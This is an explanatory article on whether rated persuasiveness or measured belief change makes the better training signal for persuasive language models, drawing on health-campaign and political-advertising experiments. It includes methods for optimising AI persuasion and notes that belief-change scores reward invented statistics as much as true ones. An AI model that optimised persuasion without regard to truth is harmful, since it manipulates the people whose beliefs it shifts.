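# Rated persuasiveness and measured belief change as training signals for AI persuasion

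## Two ways to score a persuasive message

Developers can train a language model to write more persuasive text. This training aims to raise a score, called the training signal, and the two obvious candidates are rated persuasiveness and measured belief change. Rated persuasiveness is how convincing a person or another model judges a text to be. Measured belief change is how much the text changes what people say they believe, which researchers estimate by comparing people who received it with people who did not.

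Ratings are much cheaper to collect than measurements of belief change. One reader can rate dozens of texts in an afternoon, while an experiment may need hundreds of people to measure the effect of a single text. If texts always ranked the same on both measures, developers could save money by collecting only ratings. Health campaigners and political advertisers faced this choice before language models existed. The choice matters more in training, because training strongly optimises a model for whichever measure the developer picks.

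### Rated persuasiveness

Health researchers call these ratings perceived message effectiveness, but their questionnaires measure rather different things under that name. *Developing the Message Assessment Scale for Tobacco Prevention Campaigns* describes a six-item scale about the advertisement itself. Viewers rate from one to five how far they agree that it is powerful, meaningful, informative, convincing, worth remembering and able to capture their attention. The University of North Carolina scale, used in *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages*, has three items about the reader, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke." In *Message perceptions and effects perceptions as proxies for behavioral impact*, Baig, Noar and colleagues (2021) use "message perceptions" for judgements of a message's persuasive potential and "effects perceptions" for judgements of its impact on behaviour.

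Raters also differ in whom they imagine being persuaded. If a question doesn't specify the audience, some raters may judge whether the message convinces them, and others whether it would convince other people. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), a study of 155 students and 100 community members, found that most people had more than one person or group in mind, that the choice varied by message and by judge, and that ratings rose with the number of people or groups chosen. A message's score can therefore depend partly on the audience raters pictured.

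A rater can choose between messages instead of placing each on a scale. In *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people*, 147 participants picked the most and the least effective warning from a set, and each warning's score was its share of "most" votes minus its share of "least" votes. A warning that listed several cancers scored highest, with shares of 29.9% and 1.4%. Developers of language models mostly use the simplest version, a pairwise choice, in which the rater picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. The rater may be a member of the intended audience, an expert, or a judge model, which is a language model that rates texts in place of a human.

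All of these ratings are opinions about a text. A reader can give an argument the top rating without changing her belief at all, and health campaigns provide some evidence that ratings mispredict a message's effects.

### Measured belief change

Write Y(1) for the belief that a person would state after receiving a message, and Y(0) for the belief that the same person would state without it. The effect of the message on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, set out this definition together with its well-known difficulty, which is that nobody can observe both numbers for one person. So researchers decide at random who gets the message, and compare averages:

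effect = average outcome with the message − average outcome without it

Measuring belief change requires a control group, because people's answers can change even without a persuasive message. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked respondents the same two-option question twice within one survey, a few other questions apart. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% gave a different answer the second time (random answering would produce 50%). If researchers only compared each person's answers before and after a message, a message with no effect would therefore appear to have changed many people's minds.

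Averaging over many people removes much of this random movement, but leaves any drift they all share. In an invented example, two groups each rate their support for a policy twice, from 0 to 100, and only one group reads an argument for the policy between the two ratings.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Read something unrelated | 50 | 55 | +5 |

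The argument's effect is 3 points. The other 5 would have happened anyway, perhaps because of a news story that week, or because people become more favorable to a policy after spending ten minutes on a survey about it. A reader who went from 45 to 60 might have reached 57 or 65 without the argument, and we can't tell which from her two answers.

A third signal, declared change, is easy to confuse with a measured effect. It is a person's own report that a message changed their mind, with no comparison group. Pollsters collect it when they ask whether a scandal makes you more or less likely to vote for someone. It is a poor substitute for an experiment. In Graham and Coppock's comparisons, declared change had the opposite sign to the experimental estimate in 12 of 20 cases, and the *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* does not change that count.

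### From a score to a trained model

A model produces more text in training than any panel of readers can score. Developers therefore collect scores for a sample of texts and fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the score of any new text.

For pairwise ratings the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each text a hidden score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

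P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. For example, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses maximum likelihood to fit a reward model to 10,000 choices between pairs of machine-written film reviews. The choices come from a simulated rater that makes random errors.

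The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two messages' scores, so the scores have no natural unit. A higher score for message A means that it would usually beat message B in a comparison, even if A would not change anyone's beliefs.

For belief data, each participant typically sees one text and then gives one number, so the reward model is a regression that predicts the final belief from the text and usually the person's starting belief. The model can omit the control group's average, since subtracting the same amount from every text's score doesn't change their ranking. That average is still the only way to find out whether any of the texts work. Random assignment is harder to omit. If people who already leaned towards the policy were more likely to see text A, the regression will attribute to A agreement that the text did not cause. This problem is worse in conversations,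 because a chatbot's replies depend on what the listener types, so friendly and hostile listeners get different replies.

Developers can use these scores in several ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which they select examples that scored well and train the model on them so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. This does not require a reward model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used 9,270 highly persuasive conversations as the examples.

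In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring text more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because otherwise the text can degenerate into something odd that still scores well. *ToMAP* (2025) trains a persuader this way. Its main reward is the shift in agreement of a simulated listener, a language model that plays the person being persuaded.

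Best-of-k selection does not change the writing model. The model drafts k candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the system sends the one with the highest score. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another. Only the order of the candidates matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is optimal for best-of-k, although in reinforcement learning the same reward model can do worse than a less accurate one. This proof helps little if the scores come from the wrong signal, because a larger k also increases the effect of any bias in the scores. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) applied four reward models to replies from a small Llama model, and with all four, the share of winning replies that contained bold text or lists grew with the number of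 candidates.

Some methods train on pairs directly, without a separate reward model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) compares training stages, including one such method called IPO, by the attitude change they produced. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive text raised mean attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178, and this was the only one of the study's hypotheses that the data supported. The paper conjectures that IPO, which aims at winning a comparison between two replies, may not directly optimise mean attitude change. This is the simplest form of the concern that training on ratings may not maximise belief change.

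### What a stated belief leaves out

Measured belief change also has gaps: it does not capture whether a message is true or, unless researchers follow up, how long its effect lasts. An invented statistic that moves readers by four points scores the same as a real one that moves them equally. If researchers ask their question only minutes after the message, a shift that vanishes by the following week counts the same as one that lasts for years.

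Politeness can also affect the answers. Someone who has just read three paragraphs in favour of a policy can guess what the researcher would like to hear about it, and may answer accordingly. Survey researchers call this a demand effect. A control group does not remove it, because its members have read no message to be polite about. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, cite earlier work that found scant evidence of demand effects in surveys, but they expect something similar when a survey repeats a question. Some people dislike disagreeing. Others may assume that no survey would ask the same thing twice, and so give their opinion of the argument when asked about the policy.

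### Does asking twice change the answer?

Asking about a belief both before and after a message greatly reduces the number of respondents needed, which matters to anyone who wants to score thousands of texts. In a post-only design, researchers ask once, after the message. In a repeated-measures design they also ask beforehand, which lets them subtract much of the difference between people. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an estimate from earlier work that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations 80% of the time takes around 1,000 respondents if they answer once, and 200 to 600 if they answer twice.

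The opening question may affect the later answer. People may stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would shrink the measured effect, or take the repeated question as an invitation to revise it, which would inflate the effect. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs in six studies and found that repeated measures tended to give the same results with much more precision.

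Jordan and colleagues then ran a far larger test. They put 13,163 American adults, in three separate samples, through six classic experiments and randomized which experiments used which design. The repeated design shrank the effects by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In one sample, telling people that foreign aid takes about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 0.111 on a 0-to-1 scale under the post-only design and by 0.068 under the repeated one. But the repeated design also cut standard errors by about half, and the researchers still recommend it in most cases, because a slightly low estimate with little noise is usually closer to the truth than an unbiased estimate with a lot of noise. A later version of the study, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, keeps the finding and recommends the design for "many"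 applications.

Consistency pressure is a plausible cause. The shrinkage was 54% among respondents who correctly reported whether their answer had moved, and 2% among the rest. Jordan and colleagues caution against relying on this comparison because respondents gave those reports after the treatment, which may have affected the reports.

McDonald and Hanmer got the opposite result. In two experiments with about 2,000 people each, some respondents read one argument and answered once, while others gave an opinion, read two arguments in turn and answered again after each. The argument that government negotiation over drug prices could limit access to new drugs cut support for negotiation by 23 points among people who answered once and by 51 points among those who answered repeatedly. An argument about corruption in Washington, D.C. cut support for making the city a state by 2 points in one design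 and 9 in the other.

McDonald and Hanmer point out that they left no gap between the repeated questions, but spacing alone is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because Jordan and colleagues varied the distance and found that it hardly mattered. The difference in control groups is a more likely explanation. In the three experiments where Jordan and colleagues compared separate groups, the control group also answered twice, so any effect of re-asking alone cancelled out. McDonald and Hanmer measured each shift from the same respondents' opening answers, and nobody in their study answered twice without an argument in between. Carryover, in which an earlier treatment still affects a later answer, is a further problem for designs that show each person several treatments. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show for the two-period case that pooling the answers recovers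 the average effect only if the average carryover is the same in both orders.

For a training signal, how messages rank matters more than the size of their effects. If asking people twice shrinks every effect by a fifth, the ranking stays the same. But in the statehood experiment, an argument about taxes beat the corruption argument by 3.4 points in the post-only design and by 0.3 points in the repeated one. Those estimates are noisy, and neither post-only effect was statistically significant. Still, the safest signal comes from asking everyone twice, including the control group, with one message per person.

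### The claim to be tested

The suspicion about ratings is that a model trained on them would learn to sound persuasive, while a model trained on measured belief change would learn to persuade. It breaks into three claims:

1. Rated persuasiveness and measured belief change rank messages differently.
2. Ratings reward length, confidence and fluency.
3. The features that move beliefs are different ones.

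Ratings might reward length and still pick the messages that change the most minds, if long messages also change more minds. Rated persuasiveness and measured belief change might also rank messages differently simply because both are noisy, since two noisy measures of the same quality will sometimes disagree.

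## Health campaigns that chose messages by rated persuasiveness

Before buying airtime, designers of health campaigns usually ask members of the intended audience to rate how persuasive each draft message is. They then run the highest-rated message. According to the National Communication Association, an American scholarly body, such shortcuts are appealing because running a small version of the whole campaign takes too long and costs too much, and public campaigns rarely have a commercial advertiser's budget.

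Tobacco campaigns often use ratings. Noar, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *Perceived Message Effectiveness Measures in Tobacco Education Campaigns*, found 75 studies from 21 countries that together used 126 different rating measures. One of these, the six-item scale about whether an advertisement is powerful, convincing and so on, helped shape The Real Cost, a campaign the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2014 to keep teenagers from smoking.

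Health researchers contrast these ratings with "actual message effectiveness", a message's effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Designers need the ratings to rank messages in order of actual effectiveness, so if the audience rates message A above message B, A should also change more people.

### The correlations behind the practice

The best-known evidence for ratings comes from Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. They pooled 40 cases and found a correlation of .41 between ratings and attitudes. This figure includes a correction for measurement error, because noisy questionnaires make two things look less related than they are. The standard correction is

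corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the attitude measure)

where a reliability of 1 means no measurement error. If both reliabilities were 0.8, for instance, an observed correlation of .33 would become .41. Dillard and colleagues concluded that their results demonstrate the value of ratings in developing campaigns.

Smokers can change their attitudes without quitting. Noar, Barker, Bell and Yzer later pooled six studies that followed adult smokers over time after they rated anti-smoking messages. Higher ratings were associated with stronger intentions to quit (a correlation of .26) and with more attempts to stop or other steps towards quitting (.20). Both correlations are modest, but the second includes behaviour, and the smokers rated the messages before these outcomes were measured.

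### O'Keefe's count of 151 pairs

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe checked the decision that designers actually make. He gathered 35 studies that had both ratings and measured effects for two or more messages. They yielded 151 pairs, and he asked how often the higher-rated message in a pair was also the more effective one. The answer was 58%, which is not significantly better than a coin toss. He also took the rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects in each study, and the average was −.053, which is effectively zero. (The two results can differ because a study with many messages contributes many pairs but only one correlation.)

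Ratings could still be somewhat useful, even though they did not predict the more effective message significantly better than chance. If the 151 pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, so the true share of correct predictions could be anywhere from 50% to 66%. The margin is probably wider, since many of the pairs come from the same studies. When the gap between two ratings was relatively large or statistically clear, the higher-rated message was more effective in 64% to 67% of pairs, which was significantly better than chance. A designer who acted only on such gaps would still choose the less effective message about one time in three.

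### Why a correlation across people cannot rank messages

O'Keefe explained in a later essay how ratings could correlate with attitudes at .41 and still be such a poor guide to choosing messages. The correlations that Dillard, Noar and others pooled are individual-level. They show whether people who give higher ratings also have more favourable attitudes or are more likely to quit. A designer needs a message-level correlation, which shows whether messages with higher average ratings also have larger average effects. O'Keefe invented a dataset of 12 people and three messages to show how much the two correlations can differ.

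| Message | Each person's rating and outcome | Average rating | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (78, 82), (68, 72), (58, 62), (48, 52) | 63 | 67 |

Ratings and outcomes correlate at .96 across the 12 people, but their rank correlation across the three messages is −1.00. A designer who chose by rating would therefore run message A, which had the worst outcomes of the three.

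The individual-level correlation is .96 even though the ratings rank the messages exactly backwards, because people differ much more than messages do. To calculate the correlation, we find the difference between each person's rating and the average rating, multiply it by the difference between their outcome and the average outcome, and add up the products. Here they sum to 1,468. Differences between people who saw the same message contribute 1,500, and differences between messages contribute −32. The largest sum possible with this spread of scores is 1,532, so the correlation is 1,468 / 1,532 = .96. If the ratings had ranked the messages perfectly, the −32 would have been +32 and the correlation would have been 1.00.

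O'Keefe also suggested that individual-level correlations are usually positive because people's prior views affect both their ratings and their behavior. A smoker who has already set a date to quit might find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and quit a month later, while a committed smoker finds it stupid and carries on smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advertisement had no effect on anyone. There is a good deal of evidence that prior views affect ratings. Nonsmokers tend to rate anti-smoking messages higher than smokers do, and people vaccinated against HPV rate messages promoting the vaccine higher than unvaccinated people do.

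Some studies that researchers cited in support of ratings could not have ranked messages. In one study of HIV testing, every participant saw the same three advertisements and the same booklet, so the study had no other messages to compare them with.

O'Keefe's statistical point seems to me hard to dispute, though he may go slightly too far in calling individual-level correlations irrelevant.

A causal argument could lend some support to choosing messages by their ratings. If finding a message convincing changes a person's attitude, then a message that more people find convincing should change more attitudes. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (Dillard, Shen and Vail, 2007) defended this premise with four datasets and one experiment with 119 people, whose results favoured the view that ratings influence attitudes over the reverse. But in a later survey that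 followed 1,128 young people through five waves of The Real Cost, ratings predicted later beliefs about smoking and beliefs also predicted later ratings. The causal argument also predicts that higher-rated messages will usually win, and O'Keefe's 151 pairs give that prediction little support.

### The replies to O'Keefe

Three replies to O'Keefe's count appeared the same year. In one, Joseph Cappella argued that ratings are a reliable, valid and efficient measure. In another, *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, Davis and Duke (2018) pointed to the results of actual campaigns. Their argument has some merit, since evaluators credit The Real Cost, which relied on ratings, with preventing a substantial number of young people from starting to smoke. But a successful campaign doesn't show that its designers picked the best of their drafts, because the rejected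 advertisements never ran and might have worked just as well.

Noar, Barker and Yzer objected to the count because the 35 studies used very different rating questions, and some of their design decisions may have artificially lowered the success rate. If a few of the scales are good and most are bad, an average across all of them is a poor guide to how well the good ones work.

O'Keefe's own later work strengthens a further objection, that the benchmark is noisy. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed meta-analyses of message design choices and found that the typical average effect was a correlation of about .10, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The option that was better on average did not reliably do better in new settings.

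Differences this small are hard to detect. Suppose 50 people see each of two messages, and the better message has a true advantage of 0.2 standard deviations. The worse message will score higher in about 16% of such experiments, or 31% if the true advantage is 0.1. Even ratings that always identified the better message would therefore seem wrong for 16% or 31% of pairs.

It is possible to correct for this roughly. Let a be the share of pairs in which ratings identify the truly better message, and q the share in which the experiment does. If their errors are unrelated,

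observed agreement = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

With 58% agreement, a is about 62% if q is 84%, and about 71% if q is 69%. So the ratings could be moderately useful, with noise in the experiments lowering the agreement. But the data don't establish this, because pure guesswork would produce 50% agreement at any level of noise, and 58% is not clearly different from 50%. When two messages are nearly equal in effect, a campaign also loses very little by choosing the worse one.

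### Asking people about themselves

The complaint about mixed measures led to a proposal to ask people specifically how a message affects them. Their answers are called effects perceptions, to distinguish them from message perceptions, which are judgements of the advertisement itself. The questions mention the behaviour that the campaign is meant to change, so the answers should predict that behaviour better than message perceptions do.

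Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, showed each of 3,001 Australian drinkers one of three pieces of advice, such as "Keep count of your drinks". Participants answered four questions about the advice's effect on them (effects perceptions) and two about whether it was believable and easy to understand (message perceptions). Three weeks later, 1,749 of them reported how often they had followed the advice. Effects perceptions predicted this behaviour with a standardized coefficient of 0.17, against 0.07 for message perceptions, after adjustment for how often people had already been doing what the advice recommended. With both in the same model, message perceptions were no longer a significant predictor. Baig and colleagues found a similar gap with messages about toxic chemicals in cigarettes, where only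 effects perceptions statistically accounted for some of the messages' impact on attempts to quit.

These results also compare people rather than messages. A smoker who is about to quit is likely to agree that an advertisement "makes me want to quit", whichever advertisement she has just seen. Questions about oneself might therefore be better than questions about the message at predicting who will quit, but no better at showing which message to run. Adjusting for past behaviour, as Jongenelis and colleagues did, only partly solves this problem, because two people who drink the same amount can differ in how ready they are to drink less.

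Asking about other people instead is also difficult, because people judge influence on others differently from influence on themselves. In *The first-person effect*, Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from two earlier meta-analyses. When being swayed seemed undesirable, as with most commercial and political advertisements, people thought others were more affected than themselves, by 0.83 standard deviations. For public service announcements the gap reversed, and people claimed to be slightly more affected than others, by 0.16 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that people are flattered to think they resist sales pitches but respond to appeals to drive sober. The reversal is the less certain finding, because it appeared only after Moser and colleagues excluded some studies from the original meta-analyses.

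These studies compare two opinions without measuring the messages' effects, so they can't show which opinion is wrong. They show that changing "you" to "other people" in a rating question can change the answer a lot. The ranking of messages stays the same if every rating shifts equally, but it may change when one draft makes being persuaded look admirable and another makes it look gullible.

### A randomized trial of vaping advertisements

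Ma and colleagues later ran a randomized trial relevant to both kinds of question. In 2021 they recruited 1,514 American adolescents aged 13 to 17 who vaped or were open to vaping. One group watched Real Cost ads about the health harms of vaping, a second watched Real Cost ads about addiction, and a control group watched neutral videos on topics such as how vaping devices are made. Participants watched the same three videos each week for three weeks. They rated the videos on both scales, and after another week they answered a final set of questions about whether they might vape.

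The campaign's advertisements reduced susceptibility to vaping, as their ratings had suggested. On scales from 1 to 5, they scored 3.89 for effects perceptions, against 2.91 for the neutral videos, and 4.28 for message perceptions, against 4.03. At the final visit, susceptibility on a scale from 1 to 4 averaged 2.18 among those who had seen the advertisements and 2.36 in the control group. Effects perceptions predicted an individual's susceptibility more strongly than message perceptions did.

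Some researchers treat this as an answer to O'Keefe. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, for example, cites the trial as evidence against his criticism when it justifies using ratings to score advertisements. The trial supports this argument less than it appears to. A campaign designer can tell a professional anti-vaping advertisement from black text about nicotine farming without a rating panel. Comparing the two sets of real advertisements is a harder and more useful test. Participants rated the health advertisements significantly higher than the addiction ones on both effects perceptions (3.99 against 3.80) and message perceptions (4.32 against 4.23). Final susceptibility was 2.16 in the health group and 2.21 in the addiction group, a difference in the predicted direction but well short of statistical significance (p = .445).

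The ratings ranked all three groups in the correct order, which random guessing would do one time in six. The sizes of the differences matched less well, as the advertisements outperformed the neutral videos by 0.89 standard deviations on effects perceptions but by 0.17 on susceptibility to vaping.

Ma and colleagues also report a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In their model, effects perceptions accounted for 100% of the advertisements' impact on susceptibility, and message perceptions for 17%. The 100% figure is easy to over-interpret, because the trial randomized which videos adolescents saw but not how they rated them. Adolescents who were never likely to vape would tend to rate anti-vaping advertisements highly and also report low susceptibility. The model adjusted for demographics and earlier exposure to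 the campaign, but it had no measure of susceptibility from before the first video, so it could not adjust for this pre-existing difference.

### Rating winners during the COVID-19 pandemic

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* (Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to what campaigns do. In the first months of the pandemic, the researchers collected 56 short messages urging people to stay at home, 31 from research on persuasion and 25 suggested by members of the public. In two pretests with 1,596 participants in total, each person rated ten messages from 1 to 9. The researchers then tested four of the top-rated messages in experiments on people who were not already following the guidelines closely.

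The highest-rated message described doctors and nurses risking their lives and asked readers to do their part in return. The other three were about limited hospital capacity, a healthy 26-year-old who ended up on a ventilator, and the need to protect vulnerable people. The comparison was a standard public health message that explained how the virus spreads and told people to stay home.

| Message | Rating, compared with the standard message | Study 1: effect compared with no message | Study 2: effect compared with the standard message |
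|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers' sacrifices | +0.54 | 0.081 | +2.47 |
| Hospital capacity | +0.46 | 0.159 | +1.76 |
| Patient on a ventilator | +0.32 | 0.165 | +0.52 |
| Protecting the vulnerable | +0.29 | 0.159 | +1.11 |
| Standard message | 0 | 0.106 | 0 |

Each effect is the change from what people said they had been doing to what they said they intended to do. The changes are on a normalized scale in Study 1 and in points out of 100 in Study 2.

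In Study 1, which ran in May 2020 with 1,627 participants, the top-rated message had the smallest estimated effect of the five and was the only one that did not do significantly better than no message. None of the four messages chosen for their ratings did significantly better than the standard message.

Ratings seem to have predicted the results well in Study 2, which had 1,421 participants. The researchers kept the four appeals but asked readers to wear masks, keep their distance and wash their hands. This time the health workers message ranked first and significantly outperformed the standard one, and the order of the estimates was close to the order of the ratings. The gain came mostly from people who were not sceptical about COVID-19. Pink and colleagues connect this with earlier research showing that observers tend to expect people who lean slightly against a behaviour to be more persuadable,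 although those who lean slightly towards it are easier to persuade.

Two weeks later, Study 3 tested the health workers message against the standard one again, with 568 people. This time its estimated effect was 0.77 points smaller than the standard message's, a difference that could easily be chance. Averaging Studies 2 and 3, weighted by precision, puts the health workers message ahead by about half a point out of 100, with a standard error of 0.7. The winner of the 56-message contest was probably only slightly better than the standard text, if it was better at all.

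The case is an imperfect test of the ratings because both the news and the messages changed between the pretests and the experiments. Pink and colleagues note that in May some participants doubted whether hospitals were really under strain, and the later messages asked for different behaviour. The experiments also didn't include the messages that did poorly in the pretests. Many of the 56 messages scored significantly below the standard one, including appeals to patriotism and comparisons with war, and those might have been less effective. Ratings could help researchers discard bad drafts even if they can't identify the best of the good ones.

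Some messages' leads over the standard one also shrank in a second pretest. The top score among dozens of messages is partly due to luck, so it tends to fall when measured again. The health workers message led the standard one by 0.60 in the first pretest and 0.39 in the second. The hospital message's lead fell from 0.59 to 0.21. The researchers left a message about the speed of transmission out of the experiments because its lead fell from 0.48 to −0.02.

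### Measuring attitudes instead

If ratings are a poor guide, designers could pretest messages by measuring their effects on attitudes or intentions. This would help only if the messages that shift attitudes most also change behaviour most. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. It found that the relative effectiveness of the variations was strikingly similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Measured belief change may therefore be a usable stand-in for behaviour change, while the evidence for using ratings this way is weaker.

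However, testing messages takes many more people than rating them. Pink and colleagues needed 1,596 people to rate 56 messages, but 3,719 to test four of them. Even then, they could not say with any confidence which of the four was best.

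## Political advertisements tested on voters

Political campaigns also have to choose between drafts, and many can afford larger tests than health campaigns can. Over the last decade, more and more campaigns have run randomized experiments on their advertisements before paying to air them. These experiments show how much persuasive messages differ in their effects, which limits how much anyone can gain by picking the better ones. They also show roughly what such testing costs.

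### Practitioners forecast the effects

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals can identify persuasive messages without experiments. The study used 172 written messages on 21 issues, including student debt and border security. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the messages came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and prominent politicians' social media accounts. One argued for legal marijuana by citing a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans supported it. The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or no messages, then asked for their opinions. This produced 67,215 observations for estimating each message's effect.

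Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting the messages' effects. The 1,524 practitioners, from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations, made 22,763 predictions, and the 21,247 members of the public made 63,442. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages.

Laypeople were especially likely to overestimate the messages' effects in general, because they thought other people were more persuadable than they really were. This error makes a forecast less accurate but doesn't change how it ranks the messages. Once Broockman and colleagues accounted for it, practitioners did not predict meaningfully better than laypeople. The results also held for highly experienced practitioners and for those who called themselves experts on the issue.

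One explanation is that practitioners rarely learn whether their messages worked. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* reports that only 53% of those surveyed said they often use rigorous testing. But neither practitioners' experience nor the information available to them explained much of the variation in their accuracy, so a lack of feedback is probably not the full explanation.

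Noise in the benchmark is another possible explanation, as it was for the 58% success rate of ratings in O'Keefe's count. On average, fewer than 400 people read each message, so the difference between two messages would have a standard error of at least 0.07 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier opinions. Still, if professionals were much better than the public, some of their advantage should have been visible despite the noise.

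Experts did better in other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect mask-wearing compared with a baseline message. The experts were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results, although all three groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* reports that practitioners were better at predicting which interventions would do best, and academics at predicting which would do worst. Expert judgement may therefore be useful in some settings, but the study by Broockman and colleagues covers many more messages than the mask study, and its task is closer to what a political campaign does.

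### How a forecast differs from a rating

Forecasters estimate how much a message will change other people's views, whereas raters judge how convincing it is. A message that repeats what readers already believe can deserve a high rating and a forecast of no change, because those readers already agree with it. Unlike a rating, a forecast also has a correct answer in definite units.

Given how badly people do when asked directly about effects, a vaguer question is unlikely to get much better results. It might, though, because a rater from the intended audience can report her own reaction, while a forecaster has to imagine how strangers will react.

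Developers also average many ratings, and an average can be much more accurate than the individuals behind it. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, notes from an interview with Broockman that the experts did not agree with one another. This is bad news for anyone hiring a single consultant, but it is better news for averaging, because errors that differ from person to person tend to cancel. For a very large panel of equally good forecasters,

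accuracy of the average = accuracy of one forecaster / √(agreement between forecasters)

where accuracy is the correlation between forecasts and true effects, and agreement is the correlation between two people's forecasts. Suppose that each forecaster's accuracy is only 0.1. If agreement is also 0.1, the average forecast has an accuracy of 0.32. If agreement is 0.5, because everyone shares the same mistaken ideas about what persuades, the average only reaches 0.14. A large panel of raters will help a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

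### How much the advertisements differed

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements from 2018 and 2020 and about half a million respondents. Each respondent watched one of the advertisements or a public service announcement on an unrelated subject. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, how favourable they felt towards the candidate, or both, and the researchers rescaled the answers to 0 to 100. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unsuccessful tests.

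The estimated effects vary partly because the advertisements differ and partly because each experiment has a limited sample. The researchers separated the two with a random-effects meta-analysis, which rests on the relation

variance of estimates = variance of true effects + variance due to sampling

For example, if the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 1.7 points and sampling error alone would produce one of 1.0, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(1.7² − 1.0²), or about 1.4. This calculation doesn't require knowing the true effect of any single advertisement.

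| Elections | Average effect on vote choice, in points | Standard deviation of true effects (95% interval) | Average number of viewers per advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 (0.90 to 1.99) | 479 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 (0.00 to 0.85) | 348 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.50) | 717 |

(The article's text gives the 2018 standard deviation as 1.5, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct to 1.4.)

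These differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. Across the contexts and outcomes, the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average. In 2018, an advertisement one standard deviation above the average moved vote choice by about 3.7 points, and one a standard deviation below moved it by about 0.9. In *What's at stake in political messaging?*, a doctoral thesis based on similar experiments, Hewitt (2022) also concluded that one message may be many times more effective than another with the same goal.

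Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the effects would be about 100 times smaller outside a survey. They assume that every effect would shrink in the same proportion, so that the best advertisement in the survey would still be the best outside it, but they know of no direct test. An advertisement with a large immediate effect might, for instance, lose it faster than its rivals. The evidence on persistence is fairly encouraging. Hewitt's thesis concludes that such experiments capture lasting attitude change. Hewitt and colleagues also reanalysed policy advertisements that other researchers had tested twice, six months apart, and found that those that did better the first time tended to do better again.

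### Features that failed to predict the winners

Campaigns could skip the experiments if they knew what made an advertisement persuasive, so Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the advertisements for 30 features drawn from academic theories and campaigners' hunches. These included tone, anger and enthusiasm, the speaker's sex and occupation, testimonials, production quality, and whether the advertisement gave specific facts or cited a source for them.

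The researchers counted 39 opportunities for a feature to predict the same outcome consistently across elections, and only one succeeded. "Pushy" advertisements, which tell viewers aggressively and explicitly what to do or think, improved a candidate's favourability more than other advertisements in both sets of 2020 races, but did not consistently have a larger effect on vote choice. This is weak support for the idea that a forceful tone persuades, because the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy (the reliability of a single rating was 0.22, where 1 is perfect). Features that predicted stronger effects in 2018 did not do so in the comparable 2020 races.

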